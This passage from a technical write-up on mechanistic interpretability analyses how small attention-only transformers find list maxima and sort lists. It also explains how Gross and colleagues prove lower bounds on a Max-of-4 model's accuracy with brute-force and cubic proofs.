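margin = w₁ · (OV[x₁, m] − OV[x₁, k]) + … + wₙ · (OV[xₙ, m] − OV[xₙ, k]) + D[q, m] − D[q, k]

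where x₁, …, xₙ are the tokens and w₁, …, wₙ their attention weights. The model answers correctly if the margin is positive for every k.

Suppose the OV circuit copies ideally, adding c to the attended token's own output logit and nothing to the others. If W_m and W_k are the total weights on all copies of m and k, then

margin = c · (W_m − W_k) + D[q, m] − D[q, k]

The maximum wins if its lead in attention weight over a rival, multiplied by c, is larger than any advantage the direct path gives that rival. On the list 1, 3, 0, 2 at temperature 1, with c = 10, the 3 leads the 2 by 10 × (0.644 − 0.237) = 4.07, so a direct path that adds 5 to the output logit of the 2 changes the answer from 3 to 2.

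With ideal copying and no direct path, the answer is correct whenever the maximum gets more attention than any other single integer, even if it gets less than half. For example, suppose a list of ten has one 63 and three each of 62, 61 and 60, and scores rise by 1.236 per integer, the average step in the trained Max-of-4 heads. The 63 gets 45% of the attention, the 62s together get 40%, the 61s 12% and the 60s 3%. The answer is still 63, even though 55% of the attention leaks to smaller integers. Rounding the weighted average of the list, 62.3, would give 62 instead.

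*Using the probabilistic method to bound the performance of toy transformers* multiplies the margin by the softmax denominator, which keeps its sign and turns the condition into a sum with one term per token. (The post indexes the direct path by the attended token, but it should use the last token.) With ideal copying, a step of 1.236 and no direct path, each 63 contributes e^1.236 = 3.44 and each 62 contributes −1, so one 63 outweighs three 62s but not four. The post's example of a failure is a long list of 62s with a single 63 at the end.

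### Worked lists at the average step

The table uses the average step and the average lead of the OV circuit's diagonal, c = 21.7. Each list has one copy of the maximum m, and every other item is m − 1.

| Copies of m − 1 | Weight on m | Weight on m − 1 | Margin without the direct path |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 77% | 23% | 11.9 |
| 2 | 63% | 37% | 5.7 |
| 3 | 53% | 47% | 1.5 |
| 4 | 46% | 54% | −1.6 |
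| 9 | 28% | 72% | −9.7 |

These margins are calculated from averages over 151 models, not measured in any one model. The last two rows also apply only to lists of more than four items, and models trained on longer lists may have learned a larger step.

The margin of 1.5 is small enough for several parts of the model to overturn. The direct path's entries have an average size of 2.54, so they could favour m − 1 over m by more than 1.5. The direct path tends to favour larger numbers, which helps the maximum, but it also tends to favour the last token, which hurts in the three out of four orderings where that token is m − 1.

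A slightly smaller score gap would also be enough to change the answer. Three copies of m − 1 outweigh the maximum if the step is below ln 3 = 1.10, which is only about one standard deviation below the average across query tokens. For a query token two standard deviations below the average, the step is 0.97 and the margin is −1.4. The position term in the attention scores, which averages 0.31, could also remove the maximum's lead if it lowered the maximum's score by 0.14 relative to the others.

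Copying is also imperfect. Let a be the lead of m over m − 1 when the head attends only to m, and b the lead of m − 1 over m when it attends only to m − 1. The margin of m over m − 1 is then 0.534a − 0.466b, which is negative if a is less than 87% of b. In the closely examined model, the typical gap to the next-highest entry is 7. If both leads are 7, the margin is only about 0.5.

A designer can turn the margin condition into a minimum step. If copying is ideal and the direct path can favour a rival by at most D, with D less than c, the maximum wins on every list of n tokens when

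s > ln(n − 1) + ln( (c + D)/(c − D) )

For n = 4, c = 21.7 and D = 5, the step must be above 1.57 to give the correct answer. Limiting the leak to 1% takes a step of 5.7, so keeping the leak within a set tolerance can require a much larger step than getting the answer right.

### What accuracy on random lists can hide

Gross and colleagues report overall accuracies. These don't show which lists fail, but they do limit how common each kind of failure can be. The table counts the Max-of-4 lists that have a single copy of the maximum and at least one token just below it.

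| Copies of m − 1 | Number of lists | Share of all lists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 976,500 | 5.8% |
| 2 | 23,436 | 0.14% |
| 3 | 252 | 0.0015% |

If a model failed whenever one rival was just below the maximum, its accuracy would be about 94%, so an accuracy of 99.92% rules that out. But it is almost no evidence about the last row, because a model could fail on all 252 of those lists and still be 99.998% accurate. Training would do little to correct these failures, since only about six of the 384,000 lists in a training run would be of this kind.

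The 252 lists in the last row can't explain most of the errors, because the average model gets about 13,400 lists wrong. Running the models on those 252 lists would show whether they fail on them, and would take almost no time. Many of the other errors could come from lists with two copies of m − 1, but at the average step those fail only if a is less than 58% of b. Thaker's model failed on the list 44, 45, 15, which has only one close rival. Based on the averages for the Max-of-4 heads, that list should have a comfortable margin, so other models can fail for other reasons.

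Longer lists are more likely to contain many near-maxima (copies of m − 1). At a step of 1.236 with ideal copying and no direct path, a rival would outweigh the maximum in about 0.001% of random lists of ten and 0.02% of random lists of twenty. A random sample of 10,000 lists of ten would have only about a one in ten chance of including such a list. The trained models' average error rates at those lengths are about 0.12% and 0.5%. If their steps are similar, most of their errors must have other causes at these lengths too.

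Repeating the maximum has the opposite effect. The maximum, m, outweighs m − 1 as long as the list has fewer than 3.44 copies of m − 1 for each copy of m, so two 63s can outweigh six 62s, and three can outweigh ten. A long random list has about as many copies of m − 1 as of m. With equal numbers of every integer, the 63s get 71% of the weight and the 62s 21%.

Some test sets exclude lists with repeats. Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, studied a one-layer model that finds the largest of ten integers, and counted only lists in which all ten are different. One trained model gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.9999 on these lists. Without repeats, the maximum gets more attention than any other item at any positive step, so with ideal copying and no direct path, even a very flat head would get every list right. Wu's figure doesn't cover lists with repeats, which make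 up about 52% of random lists of ten integers from 1 to 64.

### How far an average can fall short

If the head outputs a weighted average of the list, leaked attention pulls the output below the maximum, even when the maximum has the most weight. The gap between the output and the maximum has a simple upper bound when the attention scores are proportional to the values being averaged.

Let the score of xᵢ be s · xᵢ, let Z be the sum of the exponentials of all the scores, and let A be the weighted average. The logarithm of each weight is

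ln wᵢ = s · xᵢ − ln Z

The entropy H of the weights is the weighted average of −ln wᵢ, so

H = ln Z − s · A

Z includes the maximum's own exponential, which means that ln Z is at least s · m. Therefore s · (m − A) is at most H. The entropy of n weights is largest when they are all equal, and it is then ln n. Dividing by s gives

m − A ≤ H/s ≤ (ln n)/s

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2019) prove the bound this way in *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Boltzmann Softmax Updates*. They use the softmax average to estimate the value of the best available action, and their β corresponds to s. *Finite-Time Error Analysis of Soft Q-Learning* (2024) derives the same bound without entropy, using the fact that (ln Z)/s is convex in the list and so never falls below its tangents.

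On the list 63, 62, 62, 62 at a step of 1.236, the average is 62.534, a shortfall of 0.466. The entropy H is 1.202, so the bound H/s is 0.97, and the looser bound (ln 4)/s is 1.12. Both hold, but each is more than twice the actual shortfall. Part of the difference comes from replacing ln Z with s · m, since (ln Z)/s is 63.51 here, about half a unit above the maximum.

*Inference on Optimal Policy Values and Other Irregular Functionals via Softmax Smoothing* (2025) derives a tighter bound on the shortfall as an intermediate step. This bound is ln(n · w)/s, where w is the weight on one copy of the maximum, and it equals 0.61 for the example. If the maximum appears r times, each copy has a weight of at most 1/r, so the shortfall is at most ln(n/r)/s, which decreases as r grows.

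The bound is very loose for integers when the step is large. At a step of 5.7, (ln 4)/s is 0.24, while the actual shortfall on the same list is 0.01. The bound has to hold for values at any distance from the maximum, including the distance that makes the shortfall largest. For 1,000 items, the largest possible shortfall is about 4.42/s, compared with a bound of 6.91/s, and it occurs when the other 999 items are all about 5.42/s below the maximum.

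The smaller items that lower an average most are therefore not the ones closest in value to the largest. This table shows lists with one 63 and 999 copies of a smaller integer, at a step of 1.236. The last column assumes ideal copying and no direct path.

| Value of the other 999 | Weight on 63 | Weighted average | Answer chosen by output logit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 62 | 0.3% | 62.00 | 62 |
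| 61 | 1.2% | 61.02 | 61 |
| 59 | 12% | 59.49 | 59 |
| 57 | 62% | 60.75 | 63 |
| 55 | 95% | 62.61 | 63 |

Copies of 62 take nearly all the attention, but they can't pull the average more than 1 below the maximum of 63. Copies of 59 still take 88% of the attention, and each unit of that weight lowers the average four times as much. Raising the other items from 55 to 59 lowers the average by more than 3, because the attention they gain lowers it more than their higher values raise it. In general, raising an item lowers the average if the item is more than 1/s below the average.

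In the row for 57, the answer chosen by output logit is correct, but the average is too low by more than 2. A later layer could round the average to the nearest integer, which gives the right answer if the shortfall is less than one half. The step must be above ln(n − 1) to guarantee this on every list of four or more integers. The same threshold applies to choosing by output logit with ideal copying and no direct path. At smaller steps, rounding fails on some lists where the output logits still give the right answer.

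The entropy bound does not apply if the averaged values are unrelated to the scores. In the experiment by Veličković and colleagues where the item with the highest priority supplies a class label, two items could have almost equal priorities and completely different labels. When two items score well above all the others, they receive nearly all the weight, and the gap between their scores determines how it is split. A lemma in *Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention* (2025) makes this precise. At a score gap of 0.1, the split is 52.5% to 47.5%. If the higher-scoring item has a value of 0 and the other has a value of 100, the average is 47.5 instead of 0, even though the two priorities are almost equal.

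## Sorting a list by selecting the next larger token

When a transformer prints a sorted list one token at a time, the first token is the minimum, which a head with a constant query can find. Each later token is the smallest listed value greater than the one just printed, so the query, which comes from the token just printed, has to vary with that token.

In the usual format, the unsorted list comes first, then a separator token, then the sorted list so far. For the list 6, 2, 9, 3, 8, the model should predict 2 after the separator, 3 after that 2, 6 after that 3, and so on. If no number repeats, the model doesn't need to track which numbers it has used, because they are exactly the ones no larger than the last token.

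### The score matrix

One way to build a next-larger head is to take a minimum-finding head and add a penalty B for every value up to the current one. For query q and key k, the attention score is

−s · k − B if k ≤ q

−s · k if k > q

Each row of the QK circuit is then low up to q, highest at q + 1, and falls by s per integer after that. The separator carries no penalty when it is the query, so it selects the minimum. With s = 2, B = 30 and the integers from 0 to 9, the scores for the numbers in the example are:

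| Query | Key 2 | Key 3 | Key 6 | Key 8 | Key 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separator | −4 | −6 | −12 | −16 | −18 |
| 2 | −34 | −6 | −12 | −16 | −18 |
| 3 | −34 | −36 | −12 | −16 | −18 |
| 6 | −34 | −36 | −42 | −16 | −18 |
| 8 | −34 | −36 | −42 | −46 | −18 |

Suppose the model has printed 2 and 3, and the separator has a very low score as a key. The query is now 3, and the head can attend to the five list items, the separator and the two printed tokens. The 6 gets 98.0% of the attention weight, the 8 gets 1.8% and the 9 gets 0.2%. The two 2s and two 3s together get less than a billionth. If the OV circuit adds 10 to the attended token's output logit, the output logits of 6 and 8 are 9.8 and 0.2, and the model prints 6.

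The query is then 6, and its row also penalises the 6. The 8 gets 88.1% of the weight and the 9 gets 11.9%, so the model prints 8. The lead is smaller this time because the 9 is only one integer away from the 8. If the model had printed 8 a step too early, it would never have printed the 6, since every later query penalises the 6.

The penalty B must exceed the largest score gap that the slope can create between a printed number and the next number to print. With the integers from 0 to 50, the hardest case is a list in which only the 50 remains and the 0 has already been printed. Before the penalty, the 50 scores 50s below the 0, which appears twice, once in the unsorted list and once in the output. A step of s = 4.6 keeps the leak to larger numbers at 1% when all numbers are distinct. With that step, B must be about 235 to keep the leak to printed numbers at 1% too.

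### Rank and head width

The max-finder's QK circuit has rank one, but no rank-one table can select the next larger token. If the score is a(q) · b(k), the keys have the same order in every row, or the reverse order where a(q) is negative. Selecting the next larger token requires the order 1, 2, 3 in the row for 0 and 2, 3, 1 in the row for 1, which is neither the same order nor its reverse. Adding a term that depends only on the query doesn't change the order within a row.

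Rank two is enough to get every order right, but only with an extremely wide spread of scores. One construction places the values on a line at 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, halving the gap each time. The query for q then scores each value by its squared distance from the point for q + 1, with closer values scoring higher. The gaps beyond q + 1 add up to less than the gap between q and q + 1, so every larger value is closer to that point than q is. But with 64 values, the scores of 62 and 63 in the row for 0 differ by only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ of that row's spread.

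A sharp threshold with evenly spaced scores needs a high rank. The penalty part of the table has a different cut-off in every row, and its rank equals N, the number of values. A head of dimension d can only produce tables of rank d or less. The best least-squares approximation of that rank replaces each cut-off with a sum of d smooth waves, like a truncated Fourier series. Around the middle of the table, the penalty changes by only about B · d/N from one value to the next.

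With N = 64 and s = 4.6, B has to be about 295. A head of dimension 8 could lower the penalty by only about 37 per value, so much of the penalty would still apply to the values just above q. Since 37 is far more than the step of 4.6, the highest score would move from q + 1 to some value further up. Narrow heads can avoid this only by using a much larger spread. Among the supervised sorting models described below, those with known sizes have heads that are nearly as wide as their vocabularies or wider, so this limit hardly affects them.

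### Single heads on distinct numbers

In *One Attention Head Is All You Need for Sorting Fixed-Length Lists*, Bagiński and Kolly describe a one-layer attention-only transformer that they trained at a hackathon in January 2023 to sort lists without repeats. The model attended to tokens in the unsorted list that were greater than the current one, with more weight on closer values. They found this pattern clearest in models with one head, while models with more heads learned more complicated algorithms.

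The experiments also included models with no attention layer, which can only guess from the last token and its position. For lists of ten distinct numbers from 0 to 50, the best guess is always the next integer, which is right at about 20% of the steps after the first.

In the same month, Qi and Zhong analysed a similar model in more detail. It had one head, a width of 56 and no normalisation, and it sorted ten distinct integers from 0 to 14. The model correctly sorted all 3,003 possible sets of integers. This did not test every list, because each set can appear in 3.6 million orders, but the positions of the keys had almost no effect on the scores.

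As predicted, tokens greater than the query score highest in the QK table, which includes the position embeddings. Among those tokens, the smaller ones usually score above the larger ones. In the OV table, each token raises its own output logit most, so the OV circuit simply copies the attended token.

The pattern fails at large gaps. Each list contains ten of 15 integers, so the next number can be at most 6 above the current one, and only nine of the 3,003 possible sets contain a gap that wide. At that distance, the head attends more to the current token than to the correct next one. The input with the highest loss was one of these lists, containing 0 and 6 to 14. The model still sorted all nine sets, which the attention rule alone doesn't explain. It probably succeeded because it had seen them in training, as Qi and Zhong suggest.

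Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, trained larger models on lists of ten distinct integers from 0 to 50. The models had a width of 96 and a head dimension of 48, and used layer normalisation and weight decay. There are 12.8 billion ways to choose the ten integers, and the training set had 150,000 lists, so memorising the sets would help a model little. Their earlier account of the work, *Measuring Structure Development in Algorithmic Transformers*, reports that the one-head version reached 100% accuracy after about 100 training steps. Its QK table has a band of high scores just above the diagonal and a band of low scores below it, and its OV table has a strong positive diagonal.

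These three projects support the same interpretation with somewhat different evidence, and two of them inspected the weights as well as the attention. *Improving Length-Generalization in Transformers via Task Hinting* (2023) explored the related idea of teaching the rule directly, by adding an auxiliary task, such as identifying an element's successor, while training a transformer to sort. This improved accuracy on lists longer than those in training, but we can't tell from accuracy alone whether the model used successors to sort.

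### Repeated numbers

If the list can contain repeats, the token after an 8 may be another 8, so the last token no longer determines the next one. The next token also depends on whether any 8s are left. Qi and Zhong give a rule that would work for lists of known length. The model moves on to the next larger value once the number of larger items equals the number of places left to fill, and otherwise repeats the current token. This rule requires counting, but an attention head can only compute averages.

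The experiments compared two models on ten-digit lists with repeats. One was causal, so each position attended only to itself and earlier positions, and it printed the sorted list after the unsorted one. The other was bidirectional. It received only the unsorted list, of any length up to ten, and produced the whole sorted list at once, with each sorted item output at the corresponding input position.

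| Model | Numbers | Average loss | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Causal | Distinct, 0 to 14 | 0.0006 | 100% of the 3,003 sets |
| Causal | Repeats allowed, 0 to 9 | 0.015 | 98.6% on random lists, 96.8% on harder ones |
| Bidirectional | Repeats allowed, 0 to 9 | 0.0003 | 100% at first; two failures in a million harder lists |

The harder lists drew their numbers from a small set of digits. The causal model had done badly on such lists, so they made up two thirds of the training lists. It still failed on a list with six 8s and four 9s, printing seven 8s and three 9s. On a list with five 1s and five 9s, it printed an 8 between the 1s and the 9s.

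The bidirectional model had the harder task, since its lists varied in length and it couldn't see earlier answers. It solved the task with nearly uniform attention and left the sorting to the OV circuit. For a list a₁, …, aₙ, the output logit of x at place k, counting from 0, is proportional to

(k + ½) · x + min(0, a₁ − x) + … + min(0, aₙ − x)

up to terms that are the same for every x. Going from x to x + 1 adds k + ½ and subtracts 1 for every item that is no larger than x. The logit therefore rises until more than k items are at or below x, and then falls. For the list 3, 3, 5 and k = 1, its values at 3, 4 and 5 are 4.5, 4.0 and 3.5, so the second item is 3. For k = 2 they are 7.5, 8.0 and 8.5, so the third item is 5. Repeats cause no trouble, because each copy simply adds another term.

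Qi and Zhong found each part of this formula in the weights. The OV contribution of each digit rises and falls roughly linearly, peaking at that digit. A start token at the beginning of the list favours larger outputs, and its attention relative to the digits grows almost linearly with the place k, which supplies the first term. The exceptions are that the digit 9 gets less attention than the other digits, and that at place 0 the head attends more to smaller digits, as it would to find the minimum. The lower attention to 9 does no harm because min(0, 9 − x) is 0 for every digit x.

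For the causal model, they suggest that the next-larger rule is easy to start learning but hard to complete when numbers repeat, and that it interferes with the averaging method. Early in training, the QK table developed the next-larger pattern and then partly changed to uniform attention. They found stronger evidence by fixing the query vector so that it no longer depended on the last printed token. The loss then fell to about 0.0003, accuracy rose to 100%, and the OV contributions had the same straight-line shape as in the bidirectional model. This causal model did better without a token-dependent query, but the experiment doesn't rule out a next-larger head that uses position to handle repeats.

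Softmax attention can also sort a list by solving a matching problem. *In-Context Learning for Discrete Optimal Transport* (2026) proves that transformers with fixed weights can approximately sort lists of any length this way, with a guarantee on the approximation.

### Heads that split the vocabulary

Callum McDougall posed the Urdshals models' sorting task as a public puzzle in *Mech Interp Challenge October* (2023). His model has one layer and two heads, and sorts lists of distinct numbers. According to his solution in *Mech Interp Challenge November* (2023), the heads attend to the next larger number and copy it, but divide the vocabulary between them. One handles roughly the numbers from 28 to 37, and the other handles most of the rest.

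Attention often goes to the wrong number. When three numbers x < y < z are close together, x may attend more to z than to y, yet the model correctly outputs y. The OV circuit corrects for this, because attending to a number also raises the output logits of slightly smaller numbers and lowers those of slightly larger ones.

Suppose that full attention on y puts y's output logit 13 above z's, while full attention on z puts z's output logit only 7 above y's. If y gets 45% of the attention and z gets 55%, y's logit is still higher by 0.45 × 13 − 0.55 × 7 = 2. In fact, y has the higher logit whenever it gets more than 35% of the attention the two share. Checking only which token gets the most attention would therefore count many correct steps as failures.

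Urdshals and Urdshals tracked how the split develops. In their two-head model, both heads first learn to copy overlapping ranges of numbers. Later the positive parts of the two OV diagonals separate into blocks, so that mainly one head copies each number. The attention scores also develop separate regions that match these blocks.

They divided the active part of the QK tables into nine regions. Five border the diagonal and cover 99% of the steps in the training data. Their average loss is between 0.022 and 0.039, or a typical probability of 96 to 98% for the correct token. Three regions further from the diagonal cover large jumps and account for 0.9% of the steps. Their average loss is between 0.30 and 0.62, or a typical probability of 54 to 74%. The ninth region never occurs in the data. In some of the rare regions, the scores don't fall as the numbers grow. McDougall likewise found that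 lists with large jumps could make his model fail.

Splitting the values among several heads may allow a steeper slope. A single head covering 51 values at step s needs a spread of about 50s, but a head covering a block of ten only has to order those ten with the same precision. Urdshals and Urdshals found that models trained on lists with smaller gaps between neighbouring numbers had smaller blocks and steeper slopes. The product of the average gap and the slope, measured relative to the overall size of the scores, stayed close to 0.5 for average gaps from about 2 to 18. They did not test whether changing the slopes directly shifts the gaps a model handles best, so the evidence for this explanation is correlational.

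They also argue that split heads are a simpler solution than overlapping heads. They measure simplicity with the local learning coefficient, which estimates how broad the region of low loss around a model's weights is. A lower value means a broader region and a simpler model. The coefficient fell as the heads split, even without weight decay. It also fell slightly in the one-head model, where no split is possible, so some of the drop must have another cause.

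### Heads that suppress copying

When Urdshals and Urdshals trained a two-head model on lists whose neighbouring numbers were on average only 2.2 apart, one head's share of the vocabulary shrank until the other head copied every number. The OV diagonal of the head with the shrinking share then became negative across the whole vocabulary, while the two heads' QK tables became similar. A head with a negative OV diagonal lowers the output logits of the tokens it attends to. McDougall and others had earlier found such copy-suppressing heads in GPT-2.

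In GPT-2, copy suppression can keep the model from being overconfident, but in the sorting model it makes the model slightly more confident. Replacing the suppressing head's output with its average over the data left accuracy unchanged, but slightly raised the loss and made the output probabilities more even. The copying head therefore does nearly all the sorting.

It is not obvious how suppression achieves this. If both heads attended most to the correct token and their OV tables were purely diagonal, suppression would lower the correct output logit more than any other. Both heads may attend more to z than to y when the numbers are close, as in McDougall's model, so that suppression mainly lowers the wrong answer's logit. The off-diagonal entries or the final layer normalisation could also be responsible. Removing the whole head can't distinguish between these explanations.

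Which arrangement develops depends on the training lists. In one series of experiments, the average gap between neighbouring numbers was between 4.0 and 5.2, and the range of allowed gaps varied:

| Allowed gaps | Variance of the gaps | Result with two heads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From 2–6 to 2–11 | 2.0 to 6.8 | One head sorts, the other is almost switched off |
| From 2–12 to 2–19 | 7.6 to 10.5 | One head copies, the other suppresses |
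| From 2–21 to 2–27 | 10.8 to 11.0 | The heads split the vocabulary |

The mean and variance don't determine the outcome by themselves. Lists of ten with a mean gap of 2.4 and a variance of 2.7 led to suppression, while lists of 22 with almost the same figures, 2.3 and 2.6, led to splitting. The boundaries may also depend on weight decay strength, which Urdshals and Urdshals kept fixed in this series. They tried three random seeds for the main model but did not test the seed's effect systematically.

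With three heads, two split the vocabulary and the third suppresses copying. A fourth head copies all the numbers. One head is enough for 100% accuracy, so these arrangements only reduce the loss or the size of the weights.

### Agents that sort by swapping neighbours

A sorting model can also choose actions instead of printing tokens. In *Higher Embedding Dimension Creates a Stronger World Model*, Bhalla, Fan and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train 475 small transformers to sort six or eight distinct numbers by swapping neighbours. Each transformer had one head per layer and an embedding dimension between 2 and 128. It received a reward of 1 for the swap that completed the sort and lost 0.001 for every other swap.

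They report that the last position's attention values tend to rise with the number attended to, as in a max-finder, and that the agent then tends to swap the two neighbours with the largest difference between these values. If the values had exactly the same order as the numbers, the largest drop from one position to the next would always mark a pair in the wrong order.

The order encoding is approximate. Among accurate agents with embedding dimensions above about 30, it ranked an average of 87% of pairs correctly for lists of six (about two of 15 pairs wrong) and 78% for lists of eight (about six of 28 wrong). The largest-difference rule predicted the agent's swap 76 to 77% of the time. The swap was among the top two differences 94.0% of the time for lists of six and 92.5% for lists of eight.

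Several swaps are usually correct, so these percentages need a baseline. An agent that had a perfect encoding and chose at random among the correct swaps would match the largest drop 45% of the time and one of the two largest 82% of the time, averaged over all unsorted lists of six. For lists of eight, the figures would be 31% and 61%. The agents follow the rule much more often than that, but the top-two result for lists of six is weaker evidence than it looks because its baseline is already 82%.

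It is also unclear which values the agents compare. Bhalla and colleagues call them attention weights and say they lie between 0 and 1, but their formula has no softmax and so defines attention scores. Softmax keeps the values in the same order but can change where the largest drop from one value to the next occurs. For scores of 5, 3, 1 and −2, the largest drop is between the last two values, but after softmax it is between the first two.

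The agents can also sort without a clear order encoding. For lists of six, accuracy levelled off near 100% at an embedding dimension of about 6, where the encoding was much weaker than in wider agents. Wider agents tend to have ordered attention values that predict most of their moves. No experiment changed these values to see whether the chosen swap changed too, so the evidence does not show that they cause the moves.

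## Proving a head's accuracy by checking fewer lists

A Max-of-4 model has only 16.8 million possible inputs, so a computer can test them all. With 20 integers from the same vocabulary, there are 64²⁰ (about 10³⁶) possible lists, far too many for any computer to test. Testing a random sample estimates the accuracy but can miss rare failures, such as lists with many numbers close to the maximum. A proof guarantees a minimum accuracy, and it can be much shorter than a test of every list if it uses how the model works.

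### What a proof consists of

Each proof by Gross and colleagues shows that a particular trained model's accuracy is at least b when all 64⁴ lists are equally likely. The proof has two parts. One is a computation, C, that takes a model's weights and returns a number. The other is a mathematical argument, Q, that for any weights this number is at most the model's true accuracy. Running C on the trained model gives b.

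Q has to be worked out only once, and only C has to run again for each model. Q covers all 151 trained models, as well as models that can't find a maximum at all, for which C returns a low number.

The length of a proof is roughly the amount of computation needed to run C, because a record of that computation is much longer than any reasonable argument Q. Gross and colleagues measure how fast this amount grows with the vocabulary size v, the list length K and the model's width d. They also give an approximate count of floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications of decimal numbers. They measure tightness by dividing b by the true accuracy. A computation that always returns 0 gives a valid proof of almost no length, but its tightness is 0.

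The proofs leave one gap because Q is about exact real numbers, while C runs in rounded 32-bit arithmetic. Closing it would take a separate bound on the rounding error, which Gross and colleagues leave to future work. Rounding could change the result only where two output logits are almost equal.

### Brute force

In the longest proof, C runs the model on every list and counts the correct answers. Q is then trivial, because the number C returns is the accuracy by definition. Slides from Topos Institute (2024) split this proof into two lemmas, one that C gives a valid bound and one that C returns 0.9973 for the model in question. The slides leave the first as an exercise and prove the second by computation.

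Brute force gives an average accuracy of 0.9992 for the 151 models and takes about 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) operations. That is 8 million operations per list, which seems too many. A model with 8,320 weights needs about 67,000 operations per list, because it uses each weight for one multiplication and one addition at each position. At that rate, the total would be nearer 2⁴⁰.

By either count, the brute-force proof becomes infeasible as K grows, because each additional item multiplies the number of lists by 64. Gross and colleagues chose K = 4 because it was the largest K for which they could run the proof. For K = 20, they estimate that it would take 2¹⁴⁸ operations, about 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3 took.

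### Pure sequences

A shorter proof checks only lists with at most three distinct tokens: the maximum m, the last token q, and one other value below m. Gross and colleagues call such a list a pure sequence.

A list's fillers are the tokens that are smaller than m and not in last place. Choosing one filler and replacing all the others with copies of it gives a pure sequence. The list 1, 3, 0, 2 has the fillers 1 and 0, so its pure sequences are 1, 3, 1, 2 and 0, 3, 0, 2. If the model answers all of a list's pure sequences correctly, it also answers the list correctly.

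To see why, leave position aside and take any wrong answer k. As before, multiplying the margin of m over k by the softmax denominator keeps its sign and leaves a sum with one term per token. The weights add up to 1, so each token's term can include a share of the direct path's contribution. With the signs reversed, so that a positive total favours k, the sum is

T = g(x₁) + … + g(xₙ), where g(x) = exp(s(x)) · (OV[x, k] − OV[x, m] + D[q, k] − D[q, m])

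Here s(x) is the attention score of token x when the query comes from q. The model ranks m above k exactly when T is negative.

The function g depends on q, m and k, which are the same for the list and its pure sequences. The copies of m and the last token therefore contribute the same amount F to every total. If the fillers are f₁, …, f_c, the list's total is F + g(f₁) + … + g(f_c), and the total for the pure sequence made from filler fⱼ is F + c · g(fⱼ). The average of the pure sequences' totals over all c fillers equals the list's total. If every pure sequence has a negative total, the list's total is also negative, so the model ranks m above k on the list. The same reasoning applies to every wrong answer.

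Gross and colleagues prove this differently, by changing one token at a time. If a list has two different fillers, replacing the second with a copy of the first moves the wrong answer's lead in the opposite direction from replacing the first with a copy of the second. The worst list therefore has identical fillers. They call this property the convexity of softmax, though they use "convexity" loosely.

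### One list worked through

Suppose the attention scores equal the integers, the OV circuit adds 10 to the attended token's output logit, and the direct path adds 3 to the last token's. On the list 1, 3, 0, 2, the closest wrong answer is 2. The 3 contributes e³ · (−10 + 3) = −140.6 to the total and the last token contributes e² · (10 + 3) = 96.1, so F is −44.5. Each 1 adds 3e = 8.2 to the total and each 0 adds 3.

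| List | F | Contribution of the fillers | Total T | Lead of 3 over 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 3, 1, 2 | −44.5 | 16.3 | −28.2 | 0.86 |
| 0, 3, 0, 2 | −44.5 | 6.0 | −38.5 | 1.31 |
| 1, 3, 0, 2 | −44.5 | 11.2 | −33.4 | 1.07 |

The last total is the average of the two above it. (The leads don't average exactly, because each list has a different softmax denominator.)

The converse doesn't hold. If the direct path adds 4 instead of 3, the model still answers 1, 3, 0, 2 correctly, with a lead of 0.07, but it gets 1, 3, 1, 2 wrong, so a proof that relies on pure sequences can't count 1, 3, 0, 2 as correct.

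### The worst order

Position slightly changes the attention scores, and it adds a small term to the head's output that depends on which positions the head attends to. The model's output can therefore be correct for one ordering of a pure sequence and wrong for another.

Suppose that position adds −0.3, 0 and 0.3 to the attention scores of the first three positions and nothing to the last. The list contains one 63 and three 62s, one of them in last place. With the average step of 1.236, ideal copying with a lead of 21.7, and no direct path, the result depends on where the 63 is:

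| Position term for the 63 | Attention weight on the 63 | Lead of 63 over 62 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.3 | 43% | −2.9 |
| 0 | 53% | 1.2 |
| 0.3 | 63% | 5.6 |

Gross and colleagues prove that the order that is worst for the attention scores always keeps equal tokens together when the positions are ranked by their position terms. The copies of the maximum are either all at the bottom of the ranking or all at the top, so the algorithm tries both orders and keeps the worse result. This saves little at K = 4, but with 20 items there can be more than 92,000 ways to arrange a single set of fillers.

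To account for position's effect on the head's output, the algorithm assumes that the most harmful position gets all the attention. No real list produces this attention pattern, but the assumption can only make the model look worse, so the bound remains valid.

### The cubic bound

Each case is now a combination of a maximum, a last token, a filler value and a number of fillers. There are 178,816 cases, about one for every 94 lists. The computation first multiplies out the QK and OV circuits, their position terms and the direct path, so each case needs little more than a softmax over four scores. Gross and colleagues call this method the cubic proof, and the amount of computation it needs grows in proportion to v³ · K².

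The computation then counts the lists it can certify. Suppose the maximum is 40, the last token is 7, and the list has two fillers. There are 40 possible filler values and three places for the 40, so there are 3 × 40² = 4,800 such lists. If 38 of the filler values pass the check, the proof certifies the 3 × 38² = 4,332 lists whose fillers both pass.

Averaged over the 151 models, the bound is 0.9531, with a standard deviation of 0.0087. It takes about 2²⁵ operations, or 34 million, which is 4 million times fewer than the reported count for brute force. The same method works for longer lists, where it takes less than two minutes:

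| K | Accuracy | Cubic bound | Operations, brute force | Operations, cubic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 99.92% | 95.3% | 2⁴⁷ | 2²⁵ |
| 5 | 99.90% | 94.1% | 2⁵⁴ | 2²⁶ |
| 10 | 99.88% | 91.4% | 2⁸⁶ | 2²⁸ |
| 20 | 99.5% | 88.4% | 2¹⁴⁸ | 2²⁹ |

The accuracies for the longer lists are estimated from samples, but the bounds are proven. At K = 10, doubling the vocabulary to 128 makes the cubic proof take eight times as much computation, as expected, and lowers the bound to 88.2%.

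The bound can be tighter than these averages. In *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross reports a cubic bound of 98.4% for what appears to be a single Max-of-4 model with 99.73% accuracy. That bound is about 3.5 standard deviations above the later average, so either the model was unusual or the algorithm later changed.

The proof, unlike an estimate from a sample, identifies particular lists on which the model is certain to be right. Adding up the probabilities of those lists under any other distribution gives a lower bound on the model's accuracy for that distribution too. The bound might be poor if the distribution favours lists that the proof doesn't certify, such as those with other items close in size to the largest.

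### Where the lost accuracy goes

The cubic bound for Max-of-4 is 4.6 percentage points below the true accuracy, a gap of about 773,000 lists. Gross and colleagues don't break this gap down, but the algorithm has several sources of slack.

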